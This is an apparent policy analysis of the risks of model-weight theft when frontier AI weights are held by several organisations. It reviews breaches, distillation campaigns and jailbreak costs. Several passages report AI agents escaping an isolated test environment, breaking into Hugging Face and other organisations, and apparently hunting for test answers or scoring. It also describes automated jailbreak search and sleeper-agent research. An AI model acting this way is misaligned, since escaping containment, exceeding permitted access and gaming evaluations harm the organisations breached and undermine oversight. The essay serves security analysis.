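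Google's best-known loss came through an employee, Linwei Ding. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, he had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. Economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, but prosecutors did not have to prove that a Chinese agency had directed him. He took designs for the systems that train and run models, and an additional host of Gemini's weights would not necessarily have had those designs.

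An xAI employee left a private key in code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that anyone who found the key could query at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. The key let people use the models without downloading their weights. The security company GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. There is no evidence that a state found it, though any state's analysts could have been searching GitHub.

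The clearest recent case of unauthorised access through a partner is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a small group of companies in April 2026 so that they could repair their systems. Bloomberg then reported that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to it. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had found no compromise of its own systems.

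Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how the group reportedly got in. Criminals had earlier compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI companies use. Another criminal group used that compromise to steal files from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The files revealed how Anthropic named its models and where it put them online. A worker at an Anthropic contractor used this information to guess Mythos's address, got in with the access they already had, and let others use it too.

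So an open-source tool, a recruitment company and a contractor all contributed, and none of them needed Claude's weights to do so. The same intrusion could have happened even if Anthropic had run Mythos only on its own machines. The group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention. The group got access to a restricted model, but there is no evidence that it copied the weights.

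Anthropic had another intrusion in October 2026, this time through business software from an outside company. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the intruders reached only some sales, personnel and IT systems, and not its source code or weights. Anthropic closed off the access the same day. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) identifies the intruders as researchers from a company called Cathedral, who used an AI agent and reported their findings to Anthropic, but this account is thin and needs confirmation. If it is correct, the intrusion was closer to Wiz's tests than to a hostile attack.

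### The Hugging Face breach

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in what it called a highly isolated environment to measure their hacking skills. The environment's only outside connection was through third-party software for installing programs. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that software, escaped onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test.

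According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, AI agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the company's own software for processing users' uploads. The agents then collected credentials and moved to other parts of the company's network over a weekend. Hugging Face said they had reached internal datasets and service credentials, and that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models.

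No published account of the breach reports stolen weights, and the agents apparently had other aims. OpenAI said they were looking for the test's solutions, while METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face might not have been able to protect weights if the agents had sought them, since they got deep into its production systems and Wiz had reached customers' private models there two years earlier.

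The agents also broke into a customer's software on Modal Labs, which rents out cloud computing power for AI. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the customer's code had a security gap and that Modal's own systems had worked as intended. If he was right, even a well-run host could do little to protect a customer whose own code was insecure. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers to establish what the models had done and whether they had affected other companies.

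For closed weights, the most worrying part is how the agents left OpenAI. A supposedly isolated system needed one connection for legitimate work, and that connection had a flaw nobody knew about. Any holder that isolates its weights still needs similar connections to deliver updates and send out answers, and it has to secure them.

### Other secrets that many organisations share

Defence companies and cloud providers have a longer record of being spied on by states. The F-35 fighter programme is comparable to a model with many holders, because it shares technical information with a long chain of contractors in several countries. In 2016, an intruder stole about 30 gigabytes of data from an Australian engineering firm with around 50 employees. The files included restricted but unclassified information about the F-35, other military aircraft and Australian naval ships.

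The firm was several levels down the chain of subcontracts, and one person managed its computers. The intruder got in through a flaw in its helpdesk software that had been public for a year. An Australian official who described the case in 2017 also said that some of the firm's internet-facing services still had default passwords such as "admin" and "guest". The Australian government did not say who was responsible and left open whether it was a state. This case fits the weakest-link claim better than any other here, because a tiny firm held information about one of the most expensive weapons ever built and an intruder found it.

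In the Cloud Hopper campaign, the hackers chose much bigger companies. The group APT10 broke into managed service providers, which run other businesses' computer systems, and used their connections to get into the clients' networks. In 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men it accused of working with China's Ministry of State Security. Reuters later identified eight large providers as victims, including IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. These companies had big security teams, but breaking into one could give the hackers access to many clients.

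In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the signing keys that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that someone has logged in. They used it to forge logins to the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. This was a common-cause breach, in which the 22 organisations could have lost their emails even if their own defences were very different.

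The stolen key gave access to email accounts, and no public evidence suggests that it could also have given access to model weights stored on Microsoft's machines. Even so, state-linked hackers breached one of the world's largest cloud companies, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented it.

In Cloud Hopper and the Microsoft theft, the attackers chose companies where one successful intrusion would give them access to many customers. The weakest-link claim predicts that they would have chosen the least protected organisations, and there were easier targets than IBM or Microsoft. If thieves of frontier weights chose targets the same way, a cloud company with two developers' models would be attractive even if it were better defended than either developer.

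### How often was the way in a partner?

| Case | What the intruder or leaker got | Owner | Way in | State involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Meta | Partner, probably | No sign |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | Mistral | Partner (a customer's employee) | No sign |
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Discussions of its technology | OpenAI | Owner | OpenAI believed not |
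| Google engineer, 2022–23 | Documents on AI data centres | Google | Owner (an employee) | Meant to benefit China |
| xAI's key, 2025 | Possible use of private models | xAI | Owner (an employee) | No sign |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Anthropic | Partner (a contractor) | No sign |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face | Owner | No; OpenAI's agents |
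| Fireworks, 2026 | Unfinished models, data and credentials | Its customers | Partner (Fireworks) | No sign; criminals in the first breach |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Business records | Anthropic | Supplier (business software) | No sign |
| F-35 data, 2016 | Technical data | Several defence programmes | Partner (a subcontractor) | Unknown |
| Cloud Hopper, 2010s | Clients' data | Many companies | Supplier (service providers) | China, according to the US |
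| Microsoft's key, 2023 | Emails | 22 organisations | Partner (Microsoft) | Linked to China |

The leaks and intrusions came through a partner in six cases, the owner in four and a supplier in two, counting Fireworks' two breaches as one case. The three older cases are famous examples of attackers coming through an outside company, so including them tilts the count towards partners and suppliers. Of the nine AI cases, four came through partners, four through owners and one through a supplier. Reclassifying a single case would break the tie between partners and owners. For example, LLaMA would count as a leak through the owner if the leaker turned out to be a Meta employee.

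The pattern is stronger for weights. In all three cases where weights leaked or intruders reached them, the leak or intrusion probably came through an outside organisation that had a copy. The other six AI cases could have happened even if every owner had kept the only copy of its models, including Mythos, where the contractor needed only access. The AI cases therefore give some support to the claim that additional holders add ways to lose weights, but they also show that attackers can reach many other things without an additional holder.

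Even if partners and owners accounted for equal numbers of thefts, each partner could still be less likely to lose the weights than an owner. Suppose a developer gives copies to nine partners, and half of its thefts over several years come through them. Each partner would then be, on average, a ninth as likely to lose the weights as the developer, though the partners together would have doubled the number of thefts. A fair comparison needs the number of organisations that had copies and lost nothing, which nobody has published for closed models.

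Few of the cases involve governments, and those few used different routes. Ding worked for the company he took from, the Cloud Hopper hackers came through suppliers, and the email thieves came through Microsoft. None of them took model weights. Most of the other cases involved criminals, researchers, careless employees or customers. Some of these were easy to discover because the people responsible published what they took or told the victim, which a spy planning a year-long operation would not do.

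### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already referred to known leaks in 2024, but the two accounts differ mostly in what they count as theft. The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model most likely passed on copies that the developers had allowed outsiders to have. Nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral, and neither model was a closely guarded secret.

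The Fireworks breach makes the distinction harder to maintain. Criminals broke in, and 杨 reports that the data they reached included customers' unpublished weights. That looks like a theft of weights, although it is unclear whether the criminals copied a complete, working model. They appear to have wanted access to models that they could resell, rather than the weights. Greig reports that Fireworks connected its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal login credentials for AI models and resell the access while the victim pays the bill.

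No theft of weights from a closed frontier-class model has been publicly confirmed. Anthropic denies that intruders reached its weights in October, and the published accounts of the Mythos and Hugging Face breaches report no stolen weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, but distillation does not take the weights.

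### What stays hidden

A theft becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public immediately because the leakers posted the files on public websites. An intelligence service would keep its copy secret, so thieves who want publicity must be overrepresented among the known cases.

Victims often miss intrusions that are much less careful. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests, after a configuration error involving an outside testing company left the models connected to the internet. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed. The models weren't trying to hide, since their instructions said they were in a simulation. Microsoft learned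 that its signing key had been misused only after the State Department noticed suspicious activity in its own email and alerted the company. Nearly a year later, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

Companies that notice a breach do not always announce it. OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public or the FBI, partly because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. Fireworks, by contrast, had thousands of customers to deal with, some of whom had to inform people of their own. Uber notified several state attorneys general about its drivers' licences. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a company that lost only its own weights might have no similar duty to tell the public.

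Uneven disclosure may distort the count of where breaches came from. When a host loses a customer's files, at least two organisations know about it, and the customer has little reason to protect the host's reputation. A developer that loses its own research can keep quiet. Breaches through partners are therefore probably more likely to become public than breaches through developers, which would make partners look worse than they are. But a partner may watch someone else's weights less closely than the developer would, so thefts from partners could be less likely to be noticed. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services can tell which effect is larger.

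The absence of a confirmed frontier theft is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose six holders had each faced the same independent chance of theft every year for three years, giving 18 chances for a theft. If every theft became public, an annual risk above about 15% per holder would leave less than a one in 20 chance of seeing no thefts, so a record with none would be fairly reassuring. If only half became public, the same one in 20 threshold would rule out only risks above about 31%.

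According to the RAND experts, an even smaller share of state thefts becomes public. If only one theft in ten became public and every holder lost its weights every year, there would still be a 15% chance of hearing about none of the thefts. At that rate of disclosure, the test could not rule out any level of risk.

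## Does dispersion lower what is lost in any one breach?

A higher chance of theft matters less if each theft does less damage. Expected loss is the chance of a theft multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 5% annual chance of losing $1 billion and a 20% annual chance of losing $250 million both come to an expected loss of $50 million a year. A group that quadruples its chance of theft is therefore no worse off on average if it cuts the loss per theft to a quarter.

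### The case for spreading models out

A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one it could have used anyway. If a state's own best model is twelve months behind that of a single leading developer, stealing the leader's weights gains it twelve months, but only four if it can already download a model four months behind the leader's. Banerjee gives this as one reason to doubt that stolen weights would sell for $100 million, since they are worth little extra if open models trail the frontier by a couple of months.

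A smaller gain should also mean fewer serious attempts. If each month is worth $10 million to the state, the most it would sensibly spend on the theft falls from $120 million to $40 million, and the smaller gain might not justify one of its rare OC5 operations. Dispersion would then lower each holder's chance of theft as well as the loss from each theft.

One theft also shifts the balance of power less when several developers already have comparable models. If a thief steals a sole leader's weights, the leader goes from having no equal to having one. If the thief steals from one of four comparable developers, it becomes the fifth. A government that fears one rival using advanced AI to dominate everyone else then has more developers that could counter that rival.

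Having several holders also gives some protection against sabotage. Delaney and Acharya warn that a saboteur who reached a model during its development could plant hidden behaviour in it. They cite a 2024 demonstration of "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests but misbehave under specific conditions, and a 2023 study that manipulated a model's output with as few as 100 poisoned training examples. If a sabotaged model helped to train its successors, they could inherit the fault. A country with four independent developers would still have three other models to use, whereas four copies of one model would all have the same hidden behaviour. Extra copies would help if a fire destroyed one data centre, but a developer can get that protection more simply by keeping a backup in a second building of its own.

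A thief gains less from stealing a model only if it could otherwise download a comparable one, buy access to one or build one itself. Four American developers with equally good closed models do not give China a fallback, because it can't run any of them on its own machines without stealing one. Stealing one model would let it catch up with all four developers. If the loss that matters is America's lead over China, three additional American developers add three targets and leave the loss from a theft about the same.

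### The break-even

If one holder has a 5% chance of theft each year, four such holders have an 18.5% chance of at least one theft, assuming their risks are independent. The expected loss then falls only if the average loss in a year with a theft drops below about 27% (5/18.5) of its former size, for example from $1 billion to less than about $270 million.

With n equally protected holders, each with a chance p of theft, the loss must fall below this fraction of what it was with one:

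p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Chance of theft at each holder | Chance of at least one theft with four holders | Loss must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 25% of its former size |
| 5% | 18.5% | 27% |
| 20% | 59.0% | 34% |
| 60% | 97.4% | 62% |

Dispersion is therefore hardest to justify when the holders are well protected. Against a state that would probably succeed anyway, adding three holders raises the chance of theft by a smaller proportion, so a modest fall in the loss per theft can offset it. The table assumes that a second theft in the same year does no further damage. If every theft does as much damage as the first, dispersion lowers the expected loss only if the loss per theft falls below 25% of what it would be with one holder, whatever the level of risk, because four holders suffer four times as many thefts on average.

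When holders are added one at a time, a smaller fall in the loss per breach is enough to offset the risk each one adds. If every holder has a 5% chance of theft, adding a fifth raises the chance of at least one theft from 18.5% to 22.6%, so the loss must fall by 18% to compensate. Adding a tenth requires a fall of only 8%. The fall must be much larger if the new holder is badly protected. A fifth holder with a 30% chance of theft would have to cut the loss by 57%, and it is hard to think of a developer whose model would do that.

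The break-even can also be stated in months if the loss is proportional to the time the thief gains. If a thief who robs one of four holders gains four months, dispersion breaks even only if a thief who robbed a sole holder would have gained about 15 months, because four is 27% of about 15.

### Copies, different models and parts of a model

Giving more holders a copy of the same model does not reduce the loss from a theft. The thief gets the whole model from any one holder, and the thief's alternatives are the same as before. Going from one copy to four, each with a 5% risk, multiplies the expected loss by 3.7. Anthropic is spreading copies when it puts Claude on machines belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The revenue and computing power may well be worth the risk, but Anthropic could not defend these arrangements by arguing that they reduce the loss from a theft.

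Having different models of similar ability can reduce the loss from any one breach if the thief has some way to use the others, or if the main fear is that one power will dominate. Much of this benefit disappears when a single breach exposes several developers' models. If four developers share a supplier, an attacker who gets in through that supplier can take all four models and use whichever is best for each job.

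A group can also divide one encrypted model among its members so that no member has a usable copy. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a work-in-progress proposal for a coalition of democratic countries to build advanced AI together, would give each of nine founding members part of the encrypted weights. If a thief needs the parts held by four members, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its part in a given year, the thief's chance of getting the model that year is one in 160,000. Unlike an additional copy, each additional holder whose part is needed makes theft harder. However, the parts must be combined wherever the model runs, so those machines could still be worth attacking.

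### Loss of lead and harm from misuse

A thief may use a stolen model to catch up in research or to hurt people. Other holders' models affect these two losses differently.

Harm from misuse depends on what the stolen model can do, unlike the loss of a lead, which depends on what everyone else has. A model that can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen can do so whether the world has two comparable models or twenty. Other holders' models reduce that harm only if they help with defence, for example by finding and fixing the software flaws that the thief would have used the stolen model to exploit.

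Counting only the loss from theft can make an increase in misuse look like an improvement, because a criminal who can download an equally dangerous model gains nothing by stealing one. Suppose that a certain ability would cause $10 billion of harm a year in criminals' hands. If only one well-guarded holder has a model with that ability, and the chance of theft is 5% a year, the expected harm is $500 million a year. If another developer then publishes an equivalent model, stealing the first holder's model adds no harm, but criminals have the ability anyway and the harm rises to the full $10 billion a year.

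Hacking is the area where other models are most likely to help defenders. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. It treats the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Anyone with a stolen copy of a closed model would have those abilities sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare.

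Defenders also have to act quickly on the flaws they find. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw, so even when defenders find it first, users can still be attacked if the update arrives late. Defence against a pathogen would be slower still, because a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a browser update.

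### How quickly a stolen model loses value

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a stolen model stays valuable, because once an open model matches it, anyone can have the same abilities without stealing. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

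Open models have been further behind in hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. This lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models from January to September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used its own index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months.

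These figures suggest that someone who stole a model on the day of its release would have about four to seven months before a free equivalent appeared. A major state operation can take a year or more, so its planners would have to choose a target before the developer had finished the model they wanted. The stolen model might also quickly lose much of its commercial value. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

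But an open model can be only a few months behind a closed one and still be much less capable than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the usual calculation counts the months between an open model and the first closed model to score at least as well. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. A thief who took Fable 5 that month would have gained nine points over GLM-5.2, and nobody knew how long it would take an open model to reach 60.

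Kimi K3 fell well short of the best closed models in tests of cyberattack ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The hardest goal was to use a flaw to run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, but the best closed models did so six or seven times. A thief who wanted help with the most difficult attacks would therefore still have had good reason to steal a closed model.

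Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's index, its four-month gap would become seven or eight months. However, the data were imperfect, and some private testers ran open models through outside companies that may have served them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

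The lag could also change suddenly. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, and it warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. A state with lasting access to a developer's systems also doesn't have to worry about how fast each release becomes outdated, because it could steal the next one.

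### Learning from a model without stealing it

A rival can also close part of the gap by distillation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. The White House had made a similar accusation, mostly against groups in China, in an April memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

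SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the September advisory, Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. MiniMax reportedly switched its requests to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. At that speed, a rival could start learning from a new model long before it could plan and carry out a theft of the weights.

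The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations. Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that outside researchers routinely distil the big companies' models too. The agencies objected to the scale of the campaigns and the use of false accounts and other means to get around the developers' terms.

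*China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, reports that researchers put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. If he is right, distillation nearly halves what a Chinese thief would gain by stealing a released model.

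If each holder has a 5% chance of theft, moving from one holder to four is justified only if the loss from a breach falls below 27% of what it would be with one holder, so halving the loss is not enough. Halving it would be enough if each holder had a 60% chance of theft, because the threshold would then be 62%. Even then, the number of developers may account for little of the reduction, because a rival could distil a single developer's model as long as that developer sold access to it.

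Additional hosts may make distillation easier. The advisory lists remote cloud providers and resellers among the routes that the Chinese companies used, and it alleges that they spread their requests over several providers so that none would notice the whole campaign. Even a cloud company that protected its copy of the weights perfectly could give distillers another place to query the model.

Developers are trying to stop distillation, with some success. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says its new measures have since cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it isn't sure the effect will last. It expects the measures to cost it perhaps 5–7% of its revenue. If the effect does last and the gap between Claude and Chinese models doubles, stealing a copy of Claude would save a Chinese laboratory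 about twice as many months. A developer that blocks distillation should therefore expect attackers to put more effort into stealing its weights.

Distillation is also an incomplete substitute for theft. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. According to Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has reportedly warned that distillation can bring a company close to the frontier but not necessarily past it.

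### Misuse without theft

A criminal who wants a model's help with an attack may find it easier to trick the model than to steal it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the American research non-profit FAR.AI, compares how well four leading models resist such tricks. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) into their basic elements, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

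| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

Even RAND's least capable class of attacker has a budget of up to $1,000, which would cover a jailbreak of Grok or Gemini several times over. Stealing weights from a developer with reasonable security would take far more money and skill. FAR.AI did not test every kind of attack, though, and it says skilled attackers could probably find many more jailbreaks than its automated search did. Harmful answers are also only one step towards a working weapon.

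FAR.AI argues that the safety of the whole system depends greatly on the available frontier models with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. For anything that Grok 4.5 can do, stealing Claude would add little to what a criminal can already get for $58. Another developer with weak safeguards would therefore reduce the additional harm from a theft, as a dangerous open model does, but only because attackers could already do that harm without stealing anything. Kimi K3 is even easier to misuse, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the hacking tasks that the British and American testers set.

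FAR.AI says defences already exist against every weakness it found. If all developers adopted them, criminals would lose the easier alternatives to theft, and a stolen copy without safeguards would become more valuable. Open models would still be available, but they would be some months behind the frontier.

States have reasons to prefer theft even when jailbreaks are cheap. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy or repair its safeguards. An intelligence service planning a secret operation would be unwise to send its plans to an American company's servers to save money. A stolen model also gives the service abilities that weaker models lack.

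### Models that outsiders cannot use

Open models, distillation and jailbreaks can all make a released model less worth stealing, but they give a thief little alternative to stealing an unreleased one. Outsiders can't query an unreleased model, so they can't distil or jailbreak it. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country close behind the frontier would have to steal such a model before its release to reach the front, because waiting would leave it a follower. When they wrote in August 2025, OpenAI had just released GPT-5 but had another model, with gold-medal performance in the world's leading mathematics competition, that it did not plan to release for months.

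The longer a developer keeps a model internal, the more a thief gains by stealing it. If open models trail released ones by four months, and a developer keeps its best model internal for six, the stolen model is ten months ahead of anything the thief could download. The jump AISI observed with Mythos Preview suggests that a restricted model can also be unusually capable.

A withheld model might also keep its value for longer. Banerjee imagines a hypothetical internal OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could do up to 20 months of its normal research in four months, though its computers and experiments might well not keep up. Even if a stolen model speeds up research only moderately, the thief can use it to build a better one, and keeps that progress when an open model matches the original a few months later.

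If several developers have equally advanced internal models, a thief who steals one might not be able to dominate the others. The stolen model would still be just as useful to the thief, who can't use the others' models. Delaney and Acharya also want developers to treat the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security companies use the new model to repair flaws before attackers have anything like it. A thief who takes the model during that time would have it when the repairs have only just begun.

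Developers should therefore be especially reluctant to give others copies of their unreleased models. Suppose a developer with a 5% chance of theft trains its next model on a cloud company's machines, and the cloud company independently has a 5% chance of losing its copy. The chance of at least one theft rises to 9.75%, so the expected loss would stay the same only if the loss from a theft fell to about 51% of its former size. But the thief gets the same model from either company and has no more alternatives to it than before, so the loss from a theft stays the same and the expected loss almost doubles.

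## Would fewer holders be safer?

If an additional copy of a model's weights usually raises the expected loss from theft, having fewer copies should lower it. A developer could take its model back from some of the companies that host it, or a government could merge the developers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analysed such a merger for Forethought, a research organisation, in December 2024, and updated their work in March 2025. They call it a rough research note.

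Hadshar and Davidson ask whether the West should have only one project developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). The US government would have to combine the existing projects or shut down all but the leading one. They mostly treat "Western" as meaning American, because they expect no serious developers outside the US and China.

A merger would remove few holders, because the merged project would still need somebody's machines to serve its customers. If it kept using Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX as hosts, the number of organisations holding recent frontier-class models would fall from six to five. All five would have the same model, so the West would lose whatever benefit it gets from having several different ones. Taking a model back from a host also has limits, because the developer would then have to serve fewer customers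 or build its own data centres, which would need their own technicians and suppliers.

### A bigger budget and a bigger target

Forethought expects a single project to be better protected than several, all else equal. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one of several projects, and its closeness to the US government should give it access to the government's best security.

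But a merger would also change how attackers behave. A single national project might provoke more serious attacks than a private company does, and provoke them earlier, before it had time to build its defences. Part of the attack surface also depends on the number of people and buildings, which could grow.

Hadshar gave an example in the LessWrong comments on the note. Suppose three laboratories have 100 employees each, and the government merges them and spends heavily on the new project to beat China. The project might then have 1,000 employees instead of 300. If each employee independently had a 0.02% chance a year of giving a thief a way to the weights, the yearly chance that at least one of them did so would rise from 5.8% to 18.1%. The merged project would have to cut the risk per employee by 70% to bring the total back to 5.8%.

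A commenter on Forethought's note objected that this was the wrong comparison. If total staff and money stayed fixed, the commenter expected a merger to shrink the attack surface, because one project would have to check only one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. Hadshar replied that she didn't expect the total to stay fixed, because a government would probably merge the laboratories as part of a big push against China. Both points seem right. A government that wanted only better security could merge the laboratories without adding staff or money, but it might not find the political support to do so.

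Given this objection, a merger without expansion should improve defences against hackers more than defences against bribery and planted staff. Checking a software library costs about the same whether 100 people use it or 1,000, so one project with four times the budget can check it much more thoroughly. But vetting employees costs roughly the same per person however many projects there are.

Separate projects could get some of the same benefits. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the US government could provide strong security to several projects or require them to have it. Companies would have huge economic incentives to meet a strict standard if their business depended on it, though the government might find it hard to check whether they had met it. Research could also make strong security cheaper for everyone.

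### One strong project or several uneven ones

One commenter replying to Forethought rejected the idea that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, "because the overall security ends up being that of the weakest link", and added that more projects mean more people who could leak information or spy. The weakest-link argument holds only under particular conditions, but these are mostly met if the projects have comparable models and a rival state needs only one of them.

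Hadshar agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but she thought the commenter should have asked whether each project would be secure enough, not whether it would match an ideal one. She expected the US government to be able to provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. If it did, even the weakest project would be at SL4, and having several would reduce security much less.

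That is a big "if", given RAND's doubts about SL5, and Hadshar and Davidson say they aren't security experts. The companies also started from a low base. Situational Awareness' 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs* criticised the leading laboratories for measuring their security against "random tech startups" rather than important national defence projects. The laboratories have improved since, but none of the four frontier developers promises to reach SL4 by a fixed date.

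Aaron Scher, who also replied to the note, argued that having several projects is dangerous because their protection is uneven. He expects a government project to take security at least as seriously as the average AI company. Some companies will be below average, and those will be easier to steal from. If the companies' models are about equally good, a theft from a poorly secured company is about as bad as a theft from the government project would have been.

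Scher illustrates this with numbers he admits are made up. A thief has a 50% chance of success against the single project. With three separate projects at 50% each, the thief would have an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Scher then lowers each chance to 33% because the thief would have to divide its effort, but the chance of at least one success is still 70%.

The result depends on how much the thief's chance of success against each project falls when it divides its effort. For three projects to be no riskier than one, that chance would have to fall from 50% to about 21%. In Scher's example it falls only to 33%, so a thief that spends a third of its effort on a project keeps two-thirds of its chance of success there. That would be realistic if later attempts on the same target added less than early ones. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, dividing the effort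 would not change the thief's chance of stealing from at least one project.

### If attackers redirect their effort

In the earlier example, the attacker can make only four independent attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. Cutting the number of holders from four to one wouldn't make theft less likely if the attacker made all four attempts against the remaining holder. Its chance of succeeding at least once in the year would still be 18.5%.

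The table extends this example to a holder that improves its protection and an attacker that tries harder.

| Situation (illustrative) | Attempts a year | Chance per attempt | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four holders, one attempt on each | 4 | 5% | 18.5% |
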